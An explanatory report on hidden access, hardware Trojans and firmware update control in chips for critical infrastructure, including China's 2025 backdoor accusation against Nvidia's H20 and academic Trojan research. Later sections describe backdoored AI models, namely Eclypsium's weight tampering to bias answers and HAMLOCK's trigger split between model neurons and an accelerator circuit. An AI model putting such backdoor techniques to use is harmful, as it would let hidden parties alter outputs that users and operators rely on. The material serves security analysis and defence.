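# Hidden access and firmware update control in chips used in critical infrastructure

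## How a chip comes to be trusted, and how that trust can fail

Organisations that run data centres, power grids, transport and telephone networks depend on chips that other companies designed, manufactured and programmed. The owners can rarely inspect the inside of these chips, so someone else might be able to read data from a device, change what it does or switch it off. They could do this through a circuit hidden in the silicon, the firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware), or an update channel that the manufacturer openly documents and controls. The dispute over such access is sharpest for accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, which are most often graphics processors (GPUs).

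### The computers inside an AI server

An AI server contains many small computers besides the one that runs its operating system. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware for 21 kinds of component in one such server, fifteen on the motherboard side and six on the tray that carries the accelerators. These include network cards, drives, switches, programmable logic chips and power supplies. Broadcom, Intel, Micron and Delta make some of these parts, so Nvidia's customers rely on those companies' code too.

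The main processor runs the operating system and the driver, the program through which other software uses the accelerator. The processor sends work to the accelerator and can normally access most of the machine's memory. It is also the easiest target for tampering with a running AI model, according to Geller's (2026) news report on research by the security firm Eclypsium, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*.

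The accelerator holds the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers) and the users' data while it works on them. It contains a control processor, which Nvidia calls the GPU System Processor. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* describes how this processor takes over start-up and management tasks from the main processor, using firmware that comes with the driver. *NVIDIA GPU System Processor*, a page of technical notes, explains that the control processor manages power, monitors temperature and supplies readings to Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. A compromised control processor could falsify the readings that an owner using this tool relies on. Nvidia's chips also contain other control cores for video, display, security and the links between chips. TechSpot reported an unofficial estimate that the company would ship about a billion such cores in a year.

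A server's network card handles its network traffic and, for speed, can usually write directly to the server's memory. Some cards, such as Nvidia's BlueField, are complete computers. BlueField has its own management controller, and Nvidia's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* explains how an operator can update that controller from a remote server.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets operators control the whole server remotely, even when the server is off. They use it to reconfigure the server, monitor its hardware and install firmware. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that an intruder who takes over a BMC can gain lasting, hard-to-notice access to an entire fleet of servers. Nvidia's researchers have written working attacks on BMC firmware.

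Keeping all this code current takes some effort. On the DGX B300, updating the parts on the motherboard side takes about an hour and 50 minutes one after another, or about 35 minutes in parallel. Updating the accelerator tray takes another 11 minutes. Some updates take effect only after the system loses mains power completely, so NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* instructs operators to unplug every power supply.

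### From licensed designs to years of updates

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and use, and end of life. Most of the scheme comes from Areno's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020), an Intel white paper that matches known attacks to the stages where someone could carry them out.

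Chip companies rarely design every circuit themselves. They license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms and combine them with their own work using software that turns a description of the chip's behaviour into a layout of transistors and wires. A licensor could sell a block that meets its specification but also has undisclosed functions. Attackers could also exploit the design software. Areno lists tampered tools that could add circuitry to chips designed with them, and plug-ins for those tools, many of which are unsigned. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026), a study of attacks through chip-design software, reports that researchers have concentrated instead on malicious changes and theft during manufacturing.

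Most chip design companies own no factory and send their layouts to a foundry, often in another country. A foundry employee could add a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, usually dormant until a trigger occurs. But the employee would have to fit the Trojan into a finished layout that someone else designed, and the extra hardware makes it easier to find. A designer knows the chip well and can choose a trigger so rare that testers will almost never hit it. Rekhi and colleagues therefore rank designers as the more dangerous adversaries. On their ten-point scale, a plot that includes everyone with a chance to insert a Trojan scores 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores are judgements that rank plots by severity, and they do not measure how much worse one plot is than another.

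Cooperation between two stages could change that ranking. Design software assembles chips from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) converts two existing libraries into malicious ones that can hide Trojans from the chip's designers. The Trojan cells stay inactive until a dishonest foundry replaces them with active versions during fabrication. The paper tests this on an encryption core, an Ethernet controller and a circuit for moving data in memory. An honest design company could follow its normal procedure and still send the foundry a layout with places prepared for the Trojan.

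Testing comes after fabrication. Nobody can try every possible input on a complex chip, so a Trojan with a rare trigger can go undetected even if the tester is honest, and a dishonest tester could falsify the results. During provisioning, the manufacturer then loads keys and identity numbers and sets electrical fuses that control access to certain functions. An insider at this stage can compromise the chip without adding a circuit, either by loading a weak key or by setting a fuse so that sensitive functions stay open after the chip leaves the factory.

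Rekhi and colleagues say that nobody can insert a Trojan circuit into a chip once it is packaged. The circuit board stays vulnerable for longer. A dishonest assembler could fit a component that looks identical to the genuine one but has an added function. Staff who check boards only by eye will miss it, although its power draw or speed may reveal it once the board is running. Someone could also alter the product in transit, after the most thorough tests.

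Once a chip is in service, its circuits stay the same, but its firmware keeps changing for years. Areno observed in 2020 that much firmware sat in rewritable memory and ran without any check on who had written it. Vendors usually address this by signing firmware with a secret, called a signing key, so that devices reject firmware signed without it. The vendor can still change the device at any time, and so can a thief who has copied the key or a government that can give the vendor orders.

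Some engineers respond by assuming that any party in the supply chain could be compromised, which *CIPHR* (2026) calls a zero-trust model. This assumption is a reasonable basis for designing protections, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular chip.

### How a device checks its own firmware

Any series of checks has to start from something that nothing else checks. In a chip, this is the root of trust. Everything else relies on it, and it checks everything loaded after it. In Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia accelerators, the root of trust is a dedicated security processor. It starts as soon as the accelerator has power, runs independently of the main processor and takes its first instructions from read-only memory inside the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Nobody can rewrite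 that memory after manufacture, so attackers cannot alter it, but any mistake in it also stays there for the life of the chip.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of code must pass a check before it runs. On these accelerators, the driver gives the security processor the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), a digital signature, and a public key for checking the signature. The security processor verifies the signature and starts that firmware, which then verifies and loads the control processor's firmware. If even one byte of the file has changed, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Because an attacker could supply their own public key, the chip also needs a fixed way to recognise the vendor's. Many devices add rollback protection, which stops them from returning to older firmware that has a valid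 signature but known flaws.

A successful check shows that the holder of the signing key approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. The code may still be harmful, and the circuits underneath may still differ from the design. The check also doesn't cover settings. Nvidia's security processor has an interface for changing an accelerator's settings without new firmware. These settings include error correction and confidential computing, a mode meant to shield a customer's data from the machine's operator. Two accelerators with identical firmware can therefore protect their users to different degrees. In attestation, a device signs a report of its identity and the firmware it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check that it started with approved code.

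### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and documented functions

In public debate, "backdoor" often means any way into a device. Zdziarski (2016) complained in *Backdoor* that journalists apply the word to ordinary security flaws, and that this spreads distrust and leads people to blame the wrong party. This broad usage conflates four separate things.

- A backdoor is a deliberately concealed way to get access to or control over a device without its owner's consent.
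- A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that gives an attacker access or control.
- A documented remote function is a feature that the manufacturer discloses and the owner accepts, such as updating firmware over a network.
- A documented function used against the owner is the same feature in the hands of someone who has authority over it and turns it to another purpose. If they use it to disable the device from a distance, it has become a kill switch, whatever the manual calls it.

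The update channel of a BMC is a documented remote function that lets an operator send new firmware over the network. The BMC checks the vendor's signature before installing it. If a programming error in that check lets an intruder install their own firmware, the channel has a vulnerability. But even if the check works perfectly, the vendor, under government orders or in a dispute over payment, could sign an update that shuts the servers down. The owner would then lose the machines even though every part had worked as documented.

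Zdziarski proposed that a mechanism must meet three tests to count as a backdoor. It must subvert the purposes the manufacturer disclosed (intent), be active without the owner's consent, and be controlled by an undisclosed party (access). The update channel in normal use meets none of them. If an intruder breaks in through a bug, Zdziarski calls the channel a compromised mechanism rather than a backdoor, because the owner had agreed to it and the manufacturer meant it to be secure.

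The hostile update is harder to classify. The vendor has broken its promise about what updates are for, which largely meets the test of intent. Zdziarski also does not count consent that an owner cannot withdraw, so a channel that the owner cannot turn off arguably meets the second test. But the owner always knew that the vendor could send updates, so the update fails the test of access. It may meet that test after all if the vendor was secretly acting for a government. The classification then depends on facts about people and institutions that no examination of the device would reveal. The update could also install a backdoor, in which case the new code is concealed but the channel that carried it is still public.

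A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an accidental vulnerability. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, compare the system the developer has in mind, the system that actually exists and the system the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. An accidental vulnerability is present in the actual system, but the developer did not intend it. A developer can also create a deniable backdoor by planting a bug that may look just like a mistake in the finished code. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs evidence of what the developer intended. For open-source software, the record of changes may provide it. For closed firmware, the analyst can compare successive releases, which may show when the flaw appeared but not why.

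### Four questions for every case

A threat model sets out whom an owner is defending against and what those people can do. For chips it comes down to four questions:

1. Who acts?
2. At which stage of the chip's life do they act?
3. What do they gain: information, sabotage, a shutdown or altered results?
4. What triggers the function, and how do they reach it?

An attacker's access limits what they can change, and their goal determines what the attack requires. A dishonest courier can change a board but not the circuits inside a sealed chip. A foundry employee who wants to spy needs a way for data to leave the customer's building years later, while one who only wants the chip to fail does not. Rekhi and colleagues start their analysis from the adversary's intent because it determines which threats and stages are worth examining.

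Altered results are on the list because of AI. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) see attackers shifting from seeking access and data towards manipulating what AI systems produce. They list hardware Trojans in accelerators as one possible means. A very small change can sometimes ruin a model's results. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. They used a vulnerability rather than a planted Trojan, and a user would quickly notice such a large drop.

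A small bias is harder to spot. In October 2026 Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security products, published a demonstration in which its researchers remotely changed a model's weights and raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second scenario, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. These details come from a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. According to Eclypsium, the attack takes less than a minute and shows users no sign of it, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. Nvidia answered that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack.

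Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes its work as a partnership with Nvidia to demonstrate what a compromise of the infrastructure could do to a model. The demonstration is good evidence of how much an attacker could do with access to the layers beneath the model, but it does not establish how hard it is to gain that access on a well-protected server. It also does not involve a supplier planting anything.

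Thomas and Francillon break every backdoor down into an input source, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state that the payload gives the attacker. The input can be a message from the attacker, but it can also be the device's own clock, so a backdoor can be triggered without anyone sending anything.

This is why an isolated network, one with no outside connection, blocks only some routes of attack. It stops an intruder from sending commands to a BMC and a vendor from pushing an unwanted update. It also makes spying much harder, because stolen data has no easy way out. But it doesn't stop a Trojan that waits for a date, or for a particular pattern in the data the chip processes, and then corrupts results or halts the machine.

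Isolated machines also need maintenance. Nvidia's driver includes firmware for its control processor, so a technician who brings in a new driver on a disk also brings in new firmware. An operator who refuses all updates avoids that risk but leaves every known vulnerability unpatched. A device that needs regular permission from an outside server will stop working if it is isolated.

### Why critical infrastructure changes the stakes

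The same flaw matters more in a substation or a telephone exchange than in an office computer, partly because the equipment stays in place so long. Operators often keep power equipment for decades, and in that time the vendor may go bankrupt, stop supporting the product, be sold or come under a government hostile to the customer. Even a careful check at purchase doesn't cover these later changes, and the signing key may still work when the equipment is finally retired.

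Operators also buy large numbers of the same device, all running the same firmware. Engineers plan reserves for ordinary breakdowns, which happen one at a time. A flaw in the shared firmware, or one malicious update with a valid signature, could disable thousands of devices in the same minute.

Changing suppliers is difficult. Rekhi and colleagues point out that design companies depend on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips, so a buyer who switches to another brand of accelerator may still depend on the same factory. An operator who distrusts a product may have no replacement for years and have to keep it running with whatever safeguards are available.

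Finally, the damage can be physical. A power cut stops pumps, trains and hospital equipment straight away, and a machine driven beyond its limits may need replacing, whereas a company can restore a corrupted database from a backup. Updates that fix the problem can also interrupt service, because some require a restart or a full loss of power. This is a nuisance in a data centre with spare servers, but the operator of a plant that runs day and night may put off such updates for months.

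## China's accusation that Nvidia's H20 chip has a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the country's internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The H20 is a Hopper-generation accelerator that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked even this chip in April and let sales resume in July, about two weeks before the summons (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

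### What the regulator alleged

China's public accusation was very short. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it claimed that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had come to light, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

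If the technology is mature, Nvidia could put it into a chip, but the CAC did not claim that the H20 contained it, that anyone had used it to locate or shut down an H20, or that its own engineers had examined one. It also asked about "vulnerabilities and backdoors" without separating the two. Like other large chip companies, Nvidia regularly discloses vulnerabilities in its products, and those disclosures are not evidence of a backdoor.

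The CAC did not name the experts. The German technology site heise knew of no confirmation that the shutdown and tracking technology existed, and its article *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) calls it questionable which experts the regulator meant. One plausible candidate is Bill Foster, a physicist in the US Congress who sponsored one of the tracking bills behind the complaint. He had said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. Other candidates are researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that leading AI chips already had many of the features needed to enforce export rules on the chip itself. A week before the summons, the White House also proposed using "new and existing location verification features" in its AI Action Plan. A Chinese official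 could read these statements as an admission, but Foster and the researchers were describing what policy could build on, and none of them had reported finding a hidden function in an H20.

On 21 July, before the accusation against Nvidia, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its social media account that manufacturers might embed backdoors in foreign chips during design and manufacturing, then control the devices with special signals. It advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

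The summons was not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine that could have followed at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened a review of the US memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed it. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them. The CAC never published the technical findings behind its decision.

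### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In a commentary the next day, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how it could trust Nvidia and demanded "convincing security proofs" to reassure Chinese users.

On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, gave a longer reply in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber mostly argues that kill switches are a bad idea, and seems to be addressing Washington at least as much as Beijing. Reber argues that a built-in control for disabling chips remotely is a single point of failure and that hackers would eventually find it, as researchers found flaws in the US government's Clipper encryption chip in the 1990s. Reber compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Reber accepts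 optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, as well as monitoring and patching done with the user's knowledge and consent.

This did not satisfy Chinese state media. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow Nvidia's chips to be shut down remotely. It also said the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Taipei later that month that the company had answered the Chinese government's questions and hoped the answer would be enough.

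Neither side has made the content of that exchange public. As of early December 2026, the CAC has published no test report, firmware analysis or recording of suspicious network traffic from an H20. Nvidia, which denies the allegation, has published no independent audit of the chip or its firmware.

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the US Senate Banking Committee in a written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling. The CAC was therefore right to take the possibility of tracking seriously. But a product that Nvidia openly describes to a Senate committee is not a concealed function in an H20, and detecting a smuggled chip is very different from switching it off.

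### What a remote shutdown would need

The CAC never described how the backdoor would work, so testing its claim requires assuming a mechanism. The most likely actor would be the US government working through Nvidia, whether or not the company cooperated willingly. Tracking would give the government information, and a kill switch would let it shut the chips down. Nvidia could have built either function into the circuits at the design stage, or it could add one later through firmware. Firmware would be far easier because Nvidia holds the signing key and could prepare the change whenever a crisis made it useful.

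The hard part of shutting down a data-centre accelerator remotely is reaching it, because the chip has no radio or internet connection of its own. It sits inside a server and communicates through the main processor, the neighbouring accelerators and the server's network cards. A shutdown command from abroad would first have to cross the operator's firewall, and then hardware or software inside the server would have to relay it to the chip.

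The driver is the most obvious software that could help a backdoor in the chip work. Nvidia has published the source code of the kernel part of its Linux driver since 2022, so Chinese engineers can check that part for code that listens for outside commands. The firmware comes as a compiled, signed program without source code, which makes it much harder to study. Nvidia also cannot simply push a new driver into a data centre, because the operator's staff normally choose when to install one and can keep using an old version.

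A command could also be hidden in ordinary data, as a rare pattern that the chip is designed to detect and no firewall would recognise. This is possible in principle, but the designers would have to choose a pattern rare enough never to appear by accident in the enormous volume of data the chip handles, and find a way to get it into the right cluster years later.

A timer set at the factory would need no message to trigger it, but it would be a poor weapon because it would go off whether or not there was a conflict, and in whatever country the chip had ended up.

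In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to detect a common method of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve their own speed at it. The company said that the driver, firmware and silicon checked one another to stop users removing the limit, but it later accidentally released a test driver that removed it on one model. The restriction wasn't a backdoor, because Nvidia announced it in advance, but it shows that the company can make firmware recognise a type of work and slow the chip down in response, without any message from outside.

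Location tracking should be the easiest function for an operator to detect, because information about the chip's location has to leave the building. An operator who records all outgoing traffic can look for connections that nothing in the cluster should be making, although a careful designer could hide a few bytes in legitimate traffic such as error reports. Disconnecting one machine from the network would also show whether its chip needs permission from a server abroad to run. A dormant shutdown function is much harder to detect. It produces no traffic or symptoms until someone uses it, so an owner could run the chip for years without noticing it.

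Using the function on a whole cluster at once would be conspicuous, but slower sabotage might pass for normal wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, close relatives of the H20, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, and faulty accelerators were the most common cause. An attacker who raised that failure rate by a fifth would waste the operator's time and money, and the engineers would probably blame the hardware's usual unreliability.

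### What could change a sceptic's mind

Nvidia's denial is some evidence that the H20 has no backdoor. The company sells to almost every country, and the discovery of a single kill switch could destroy that business, so it has a strong reason not to build one. But anyone who suspects Nvidia of hiding a function will also expect it to deny doing so. The people who wrote the denial might not know about a change made by an insider or a supplier, and a government order could forbid them to disclose it. The denial also covers only what Nvidia has built so far, not firmware it might sign next year.

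To provide clear evidence of a backdoor, someone would have to demonstrate a message or condition that shuts down an ordinary H20, publish enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the result, and show that the responsible code carries Nvidia's signature or that the responsible circuit is present in chips from several batches. Even then, people might dispute whether Nvidia had made a mistake or planted the function. Internal documents or an engineer's testimony could settle that question.

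No single demonstration could clear the chip in the same way, because each would rule out only some kinds of backdoor and a determined sceptic could always point to the others. Inspectors could largely rule out a backdoor in today's firmware by reading its source code and then establishing binary equivalence, meaning proof that the program running on the device was built from that code. Nvidia could also give customers a veto over future firmware by making the chip reject any update that the owner has not signed as well. Independent laboratories could buy chips anonymously and compare them, although hidden circuits are hard to find.

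The CAC's silence is also some evidence against the accusation, though it is not conclusive. The regulator has had sixteen months, access to plenty of H20s and a strong incentive to publicize a working kill switch, since doing so would embarrass an American company. But intelligence agencies often keep such discoveries secret, and the CAC did not publish its findings on Micron either.

### Three reasons for suspicion

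The US government has tampered with technology exports before. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a document, leaked by Edward Snowden, from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. In it, an NSA manager described in 2010 how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to selected customers, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed employees opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco.

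The NSA did this to particular customers and did not need the manufacturer's help. A backdoor designed into the H20 would be in every chip, and someone at Nvidia or one of its suppliers would have to put it there. Examining one H20 thoroughly could reveal a flaw in the design, but an owner worried about interception would have to examine the machines that were delivered.

Crypto AG is the more worrying case because the vendor itself was complicit. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, *The Washington Post*, with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines' encryption weakened so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018. When Iran arrested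 one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, Crypto AG falsely denied that its machines were compromised. The salesman had not known that they were. According to the *Post*, China never bought the machines because it already suspected the company's ties to the West.

Still, weak encryption differs from a kill switch. The agencies intercepted messages that customers were transmitting, so they never had to send a command to a machine. Crypto AG was also a private company with hidden owners, whereas Nvidia's shares trade publicly and engineers around the world study its products. For Nvidia, the case shows only that a vendor's denial can be wrong even when its employees believe it and repeat it for decades.

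The third case emerged during the H20 dispute. On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators put some trackers in the packaging and, in at least one case, inside the servers. People in the trade told Reuters that resellers knew about the practice and searched for the trackers.

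These trackers were separate objects that someone could find by opening the box. They reported a shipment's location and could not control the chip, so finding one in a server would prove nothing about the accelerator beside it. But the report, which came eight days after Reber's post, made part of the CAC's complaint seem less far-fetched, because American officials were secretly tracking Nvidia chips.

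### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China never announced a general ban on the chip. Nvidia told some suppliers to suspend work on it before the end of August.

The restrictions soon extended beyond the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The rule covered chips from AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, although the CAC had not summoned AMD or Intel over backdoors in their AI chips.

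In December 2025 President Trump cleared sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful Hopper chip, but this time Beijing restricted purchases for months before planning limited approvals for selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of H200s shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

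By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington allowed them to buy. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced that shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

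### Security concern or industrial policy?

The CAC and the Ministry of State Security present the issue as one of security, and state media have continued to make that argument. *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks...* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the party-run *Global Times* urged Beijing to "remain vigilant" over chips after Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Geopolitechs also takes the concern fairly seriously. It describes Washington's plans for location checks as the CAC's main reason for acting, and it predicted that a formal review would become more likely if the US kept pushing those plans.

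Analysts who spoke to Feng and colleagues attribute the 2026 restrictions to China's drive for technological self-sufficiency. They describe the limited H200 approvals as a compromise that eases a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Bargaining may also have played a part. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came just days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. Pride may have mattered too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders felt insulted when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the US was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

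Security fears and a wish to protect domestic chipmakers would lead to different restrictions. A government worried about a kill switch would keep the chip out of ministries, power grids and military laboratories and worry less about companies that train chatbots, while one protecting its own chipmakers would limit the total number and ask each buyer why a domestic chip was not good enough. China has done both. Security can explain the strict 2025 guidance on government work, but it explains the 2026 rules much less well. The H20 and H200 belong to the same Hopper generation and have the same kind of security processor and firmware, so a backdoor in that shared design would probably affect both, and moving ByteDance's chips to Hong Kong would not remove it.

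Enforcement also looks uneven around military research, where a security policy should be strictest. Leong (2026) reports in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* that procurement records show a Chinese university with close ties to military research acquired H200s. The accusation against Nvidia's Hopper chips evidently did not deter the buyers, who may have judged that the computing power was worth the risk or that an isolated network would protect them.

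However, self-sufficiency is partly a security policy. The US cut off H20 sales in April 2025 by changing an export rule. A Chinese official who doesn't believe the chips contain hidden circuits could still not want the country's data centres to depend on a supplier that Washington can order to stop selling.

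## Hidden circuits built into test chips, and attempts to find them

China's regulator has not shown anyone a hidden circuit in the H20, but university researchers have been building hidden circuits, called hardware Trojans, into their own processors since 2008. Their experiments give a fair idea of how small a Trojan can be, what it can do and which tests would find it.

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, for instance by leaking a key or giving a program forbidden privileges. A trigger that requires a rarer condition is less likely to be found in testing, but it usually needs more circuitry, which is easier to spot under a microscope or in power measurements. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a trade-off between hiding from tests and hiding from inspection. Much of the research has been an effort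 to avoid this trade-off.

### A processor with a hidden mode

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, King, Tucek and colleagues (2008) set out to build a Trojan that could support many attacks. The best earlier example, a simulated IBM design of 406 gates (the elementary logic circuits of a chip), could only leak keys from an encryption circuit. King and colleagues modified Leon3, an open-source processor design, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The result was a small working computer that ran Linux.

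One modification added 959 gates and let an ordinary program bypass the barriers that protect the operating system's memory. The other, called shadow mode, ran code that the operating system could not see. It added 1,341 gates to a processor of about 1.79 million, or 0.08%.

To use shadow mode, the attacker sent the computer an unrequested network packet. The operating system inspected and discarded the packet, but by then the processor had loaded the hidden code inside it. The attacker could then log in to any account with a preset password. In another attack, which the team tested only in simulation, the hidden code stole users' passwords and sent them out over the network.

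So hiding a trigger in ordinary network traffic is practical, at least on a processor that handles packets itself, which accelerators normally do not do.

The researchers also measured how much the attack slowed other programs. Stealing a file with the real password slowed them by 1.32% on average, and stealing it through the hidden login slowed them by 1.34%, so the Trojan itself added almost no slowdown. When the team left shadow mode on permanently, the slowdown rose to 13%, which an operator who tracks performance might well notice.

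King and colleagues had the processor's source code, as a dishonest designer would. A foundry employee would have had to fit the extra gates and wires into a finished layout.

### Altering transistors without adding any

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) looked for a change that a foundry could make without adding gates or wires. Manufacturers add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how each part of a transistor conducts. Using the wrong dopant in a few places can fix a circuit's output at a constant value without changing any wire or shape on the chip.

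The researchers' main target was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys, and an outsider would have to guess among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. In the altered version, only 32 of the bits behind each number were random. Someone who knew the fixed values could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion remaining possibilities in a little over four seconds at a billion guesses a second. The output still looked random to everyone else, and it passed the standard statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

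Intel's generator also tests itself whenever the chip powers up, by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. Because the checksum is so short, a wrong output can also match, and Becker and colleagues calculated that an attacker could find one by simulation. Intel had left out the usual test connections because they might help someone spy on the generator. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the self-test as the only functional check.

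In a second design, they altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the secret key to anyone who knew what to look for. The circuit's outputs stayed correct for every input, so comparing outputs could not detect the change.

Both results came from layouts and simulations, and the team did not report a fabricated chip. Their claim that inspectors could not see the changes under a microscope turned out to be wrong. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*) made a chip with circuits based on the same principle and could tell the dopants apart with a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam. Inspectors can therefore find such a Trojan, but they have to strip the chip down and image all of it.

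### A Trojan the size of one gate

A dopant change can only alter circuits already on the chip, which makes a complicated trigger difficult to build. Yang and colleagues wanted a more capable trigger that was still tiny. They assumed the attacker was a foundry employee who had the finished layout, could not enlarge the chip or move anything on it, and did not know what tests the customer would run.

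The A2 Trojan counts events with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, instead of a digital counter, which would need hundreds of gates. Each time a chosen wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then slowly leaks away. Ordinary software switches the wire too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written to trigger the Trojan switches it fast enough to fill the capacitor, and the Trojan then gives that program full control of the processor. The attack can take as little as one added gate, which fits in the empty space that chip layouts normally contain.

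The team had the chip manufactured because existing design tools could not simulate the digital and analogue parts together. The attack worked on the finished chips, and a varied set of ordinary test programs did not set it off. However, temperature, voltage and small manufacturing differences affect how the charge builds up in an analogue trigger, so a badly tuned one might fire by accident on some chips and never on others.

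The processor was a small open-source design, and the attacker needed to run a program on it. That requirement would prevent attackers from using A2 against many industrial controllers, but it is much less of an obstacle in a cloud data centre, where strangers can rent machines and run their own programs.

### A backdoor split between a model and its chip

These three projects attacked general-purpose processors or encryption circuits. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chips that run AI models. Researchers already knew how to build a backdoor into a model alone. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a certain pattern, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Several tools can detect these models because the weights contain the whole path from the pattern to the wrong answer.

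HAMLOCK splits that path between the model and the accelerator. The researchers altered up to three of the model's neurons (its basic computing units) to produce unusually high values when the pattern appeared. The model itself still gave the right answer, but a circuit in the accelerator detected the high values and changed the model's output.

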